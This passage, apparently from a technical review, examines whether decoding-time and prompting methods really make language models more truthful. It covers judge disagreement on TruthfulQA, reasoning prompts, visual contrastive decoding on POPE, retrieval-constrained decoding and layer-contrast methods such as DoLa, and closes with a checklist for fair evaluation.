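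The disagreement comes almost entirely from revisions longer than the first answer. Sun's program allowed 128 tokens for the first answer and 256 for the revision. As a result, 595 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 revisions. The 408 longer revisions gained 7.1 points under the original judge and 4.2 under Qwen, but lost 7.4 under GPT-6 Astra. The 382 shorter revisions showed no detectable difference under any judge.

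One possible explanation is that longer answers have more chances to fail, because a single false claim makes the whole answer false. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with three claims is entirely true 86% of the time, and one with six claims only 74%. A lenient judge may overlook the extra errors and score the fuller answer higher. Sun has no human labels, so we can't tell which judge is right. We also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of finishing the sentence.

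### Reasoning before answering

The largest gains in the study came from prompting the model to reason first, an obvious alternative to decoding-time adaptation. On 200 questions, the standard reasoning prompt gained 12 points, and a prompt asking for brief reasoning and an answer of one or two sentences gained 14. Extra length can't explain the 14-point gain, because those responses averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 for greedy decoding.

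The model did better when its reasoning came before the final answer. When it answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.5%, slightly below greedy decoding. It scored 73.5% when it wrote an answer and then rewrote it, whether or not it criticised the first version before rewriting. When asked only to verify its answer, it scored 8%, because it mostly replied "yes" or "no".

The greedy baseline may have been unusually weak, though. Its answers averaged 554 characters, which is about what fits into 128 tokens, and most of the stored ones broke off at that limit. Testing a prompt that asks for a short answer without reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from finishing the answer, but Sun's main comparison doesn't include such a prompt.

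When prompted to act as a fact-checker and examine common beliefs, the model scored 80.2% on all 817 questions, 19.1 points above greedy decoding. This is close to telling the model what TruthfulQA tests, so Sun leaves it out of the main comparison. On TriviaQA, which asks ordinary factual questions, reasoning raised Llama 3 from 75.6% to 81.2% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 62.8% to 78.8%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 started at 90% and gained about two points. Qwen2.5 did not benefit on TruthfulQA, where it scored 76.1% without reasoning and 75.5% with it.

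The texts of the reasoning answers are lost, so no other judge has scored them. Given the reversal for self-critique, a second judge's scores would be more important for the 12-point gain than for any other figure in the study.

There is independent evidence that reasoning helps with recall, even for questions that need no calculation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes three ways this could happen. The model may try more possible answers. It may derive an answer it never stored, for instance by recalling that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands. Or it may recover a stored fact that the question alone did not bring up, which the paper presents as the main effect.

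*Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two mechanisms for that recovery. The additional tokens give the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. The second mechanism can lead to a wrong answer if the related facts are wrong. The paper improved accuracy by favouring reasoning whose factual statements were free of hallucinations.

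Models that reason by default have less to gain from a prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added an instruction to think step by step to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Recall rose by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

### What a fair test should report

Sun turns these problems into a checklist for future studies:

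1. Report how far the training data overlap with the test questions.
2. Use judges from more than one model family, and give their marks for truth and informativeness separately.
3. Try at least two wordings of the judge's instructions on the same answers.
4. Compare the method with simple changes of temperature and sampling, using the same questions and the same token limits.
5. Report separate results for refusals and for answers of different lengths.
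6. Give confidence intervals based on paired answers to the same questions.
7. Repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds where chance plays a part.

The study falls short of this standard in places, as Sun acknowledges in the extended version. Several comparisons use only 50 to 200 questions, and for some, only the totals remain in a log. Sun wrote new code for DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention, in DoLa's case because the official code needs an old software library that doesn't support Llama 3. The original developers might have got better results with their methods. The main judge also belongs to the same model family as the main model under test.

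### Contrastive decoding in models that read images

The debate over whether such gains are real is most developed for models that take both images and text. To stop these models from mentioning objects that aren't in the image, visual contrastive decoding subtracts the model's prediction for a noisy copy of the image from its prediction for the original. The noisy copy is supposed to reveal what the model would predict without clear visual evidence.

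Much of the evidence for the method comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have "yes" as the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) measured the method's effect on the answers of LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% as the share of "yes" answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4%. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too often, the method raised that share from 54% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

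The noisy image explains the pattern. Given that image, the model answers "yes" only 28% of the time on the first set. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes every answer towards "yes", whether or not the object is there, which helps when the model answers "no" too often.

To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues built sham methods that had nothing to do with the image. One changed "no" to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close and reached 89.6% on the first set, one percentage point more than visual contrastive decoding. Another added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt and reached 87.6%.

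Yin and colleagues' second explanation concerns the plausibility cutoff. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling writes "yes" about once in eleven tries. With $\tau = 0.1$, the threshold is 9.1%, so the cutoff removes "yes" and the model always answers "no". This is the same as greedy decoding, which does better than sampling on questions like these. Across three models and three sets of questions, visual contrastive decoding gained 1.3 to 2.8 points over plain sampling, and the cutoff alone gained 1.2 to 1.6. Yin and colleagues conclude that the cutoff accounts for nearly all of the gain, but in their own table the cutoff's share ranges from about half to more than nine-tenths.

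In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues looked inside the model to test whether these methods correct wrong answers. A real correction should push a wrong "yes" towards "no" and leave a right one alone. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes", 257 wrongly and 3,453 rightly, and measured how far each method pushed every answer. They then calculated how often a random wrong answer got a stronger push towards "no" than a random right one. A method that didn't distinguish between the two would score 0.5. Visual contrastive decoding scored 0.52, and it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes".

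A low score could also mean that the test is insensitive. To rule this out, they built an artificial correction from a classifier that uses the activations to detect whether the object is present. This correction scored about 0.88 on the same test.

As a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a constant. Adding 0.84 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, which means answering "yes" whenever the model gives it a probability above 30%, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for visual contrastive decoding. They chose this constant on the test questions themselves, which inflates its accuracy. But when they replaced each adjustment made by visual contrastive decoding with the average adjustment, which needs no such tuning, accuracy still rose to 86.5%, so the variation in the adjustment from image to image was lowering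 accuracy.

The earlier finding for LLaVA-1.5 also held for two newer models when measured by the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image.

| Decoding | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding with cutoff | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cutoff alone | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The case is weaker against self-introspective decoding, which creates its weak prediction by keeping only the least informative parts of the image. It scored 0.69 on the test of selectivity and finished 0.4 points above greedy decoding on POPE. It raised 59% of the real objects and lowered 61% of the absent ones among the ten most likely tokens at each step in LLaVA's captions, as its designers intended. The case is also limited because the measurements inside the model cover only LLaVA-1.5.

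*Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) reports that a newer method of this kind, whose contrast targets the objects in the image, gives consistent gains on two benchmarks and two models. Comparing any such result with greedy decoding and a constant bias takes little compute.

A uniform push could also inflate scores for text, since TruthfulQA's true answers contain more denials than its false ones.

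### Correct answers in the wrong words

A scorer can also be too strict. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, suspected that models lose points for correct answers that are phrased differently from the reference. For example, when asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model wrote "marble", but the reference answer was "Tuckahoe marble".

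Their method allows only answers from a list. For a question about an award, it retrieves all the awards in a database and arranges their standard names as a tree of tokens. At each step, the model can generate only a token that continues one of these names, or a separator to add another answer. This is an extreme form of output steering because it sets the probability of every other token to zero.

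The questions often have several right answers, so the score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it gives). If a question about Lionel Messi's teams has four right answers, and a model gives four answers of which three are right, then precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. On 19,137 general knowledge questions, the restriction raised the F1 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 32.3% to 46.0%. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 20.8% to 33.0%, slightly above the larger model without the restriction.

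Not all of this is wording. The list also removes wrong answers, much as a multiple-choice exam does. When asked about the language of an Indian television series, the unrestricted model answered "Punjabi", which is a wrong answer and not a different name for Hindi. El Hamdani and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the short lists with one list of 3.6 million names, which standardises the wording but hardly narrows the choice:

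| Decoding | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| Any of 3.6 million names | 29.1% | 35.8% |
| Names retrieved for the question | 33.0% | 46.0% |

The long list accounts for about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain but only a quarter of the larger one's. So some apparent ignorance is a matter of wording, particularly in the smaller model, and the larger model benefited more from having fewer answers to choose from. Blind guessing from the lists does not explain the gains, because always giving the most common answer for each type of question scores only 5.1%.

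A user can get much of the same benefit without access to the logits. On questions whose lists were short enough to fit in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% when given the list as text and 33.0% with the restriction. Smaller models used a list in the prompt much less effectively.

### Where gains hold up

Base models provide the best evidence for contrasting layers. In multiple-choice tests by Sakai and colleagues, DoLa raised MC1 for all four original LLaMA models, by 9.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.6 to 2.5 points at the larger sizes. But contrasting layers lowered the accuracy of the newer Gemma-2-2B on FACTOR.

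Sun suggests that instruction tuning already achieves most of what changing the probabilities can, so correcting the remaining errors requires better reasoning. Sun's experiments do not test this idea, and some other results are hard to reconcile with it. The optimal-control method of Skifstad and colleagues, which Sun did not include, produced large gains on newer models and few uninformative answers, but general knowledge scores fell on most of those models. Proxy-tuning also beat direct tuning on TruthfulQA's written answers, though much of its effect there was on phrasing.

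Nguyen and colleagues' method adds logits retrieved from a few verified answers. In a limited test with Google's Gemini as a second judge, the method's gain on TruthfulQA for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 shrank from 2.3 points to 1.2, but it still ranked first among the methods they compared. Results on other tasks were mixed. The share of hallucinated replies in dialogues fell from 33.7% to 27.9% for the smallest model, but the share of hallucinated summaries rose from 18.3% to 19.2% for Mistral.

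Gains are easier to verify when the model is given a text to answer from. In the tests of context-aware decoding on altered documents, scoring only required matching a name, so it did not depend on a judge's opinion. But those gains were in faithfulness to the documents rather than in truthfulness.

Two tests from 2026 add to the doubts about contrasting layers in newer models. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) applied DoLa to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. MC1 rose from 18% to 54%, while MC2, the share of probability on true answers, fell from 74% to 42%. Both scores are supposed to measure truthfulness on the same questions, so a paper that reported only one could make DoLa appear either to greatly improve truthfulness or to greatly reduce it.

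*The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026) tested 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 questions that models got confidently wrong and 200 that they got confidently right, and required a method to keep at least 97% of the right answers. The best setting gained a net two to four correct answers. One setting for Mistral-7B corrected three errors but made six right answers wrong. At a stronger setting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model kept only 1% of its right answers. The paper's explanation is that the middle layers hold little information about obscure facts, so subtracting their predictions mostly adds noise.

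The evidence on reasoning models so far concerns problem-solving more than factual truth. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) tested DoLa and three other decoding methods on QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model. None of them raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge grows steadily from layer to layer, but QwQ-32B's predictions become more certain in the early layers and then fluctuate until near the end.
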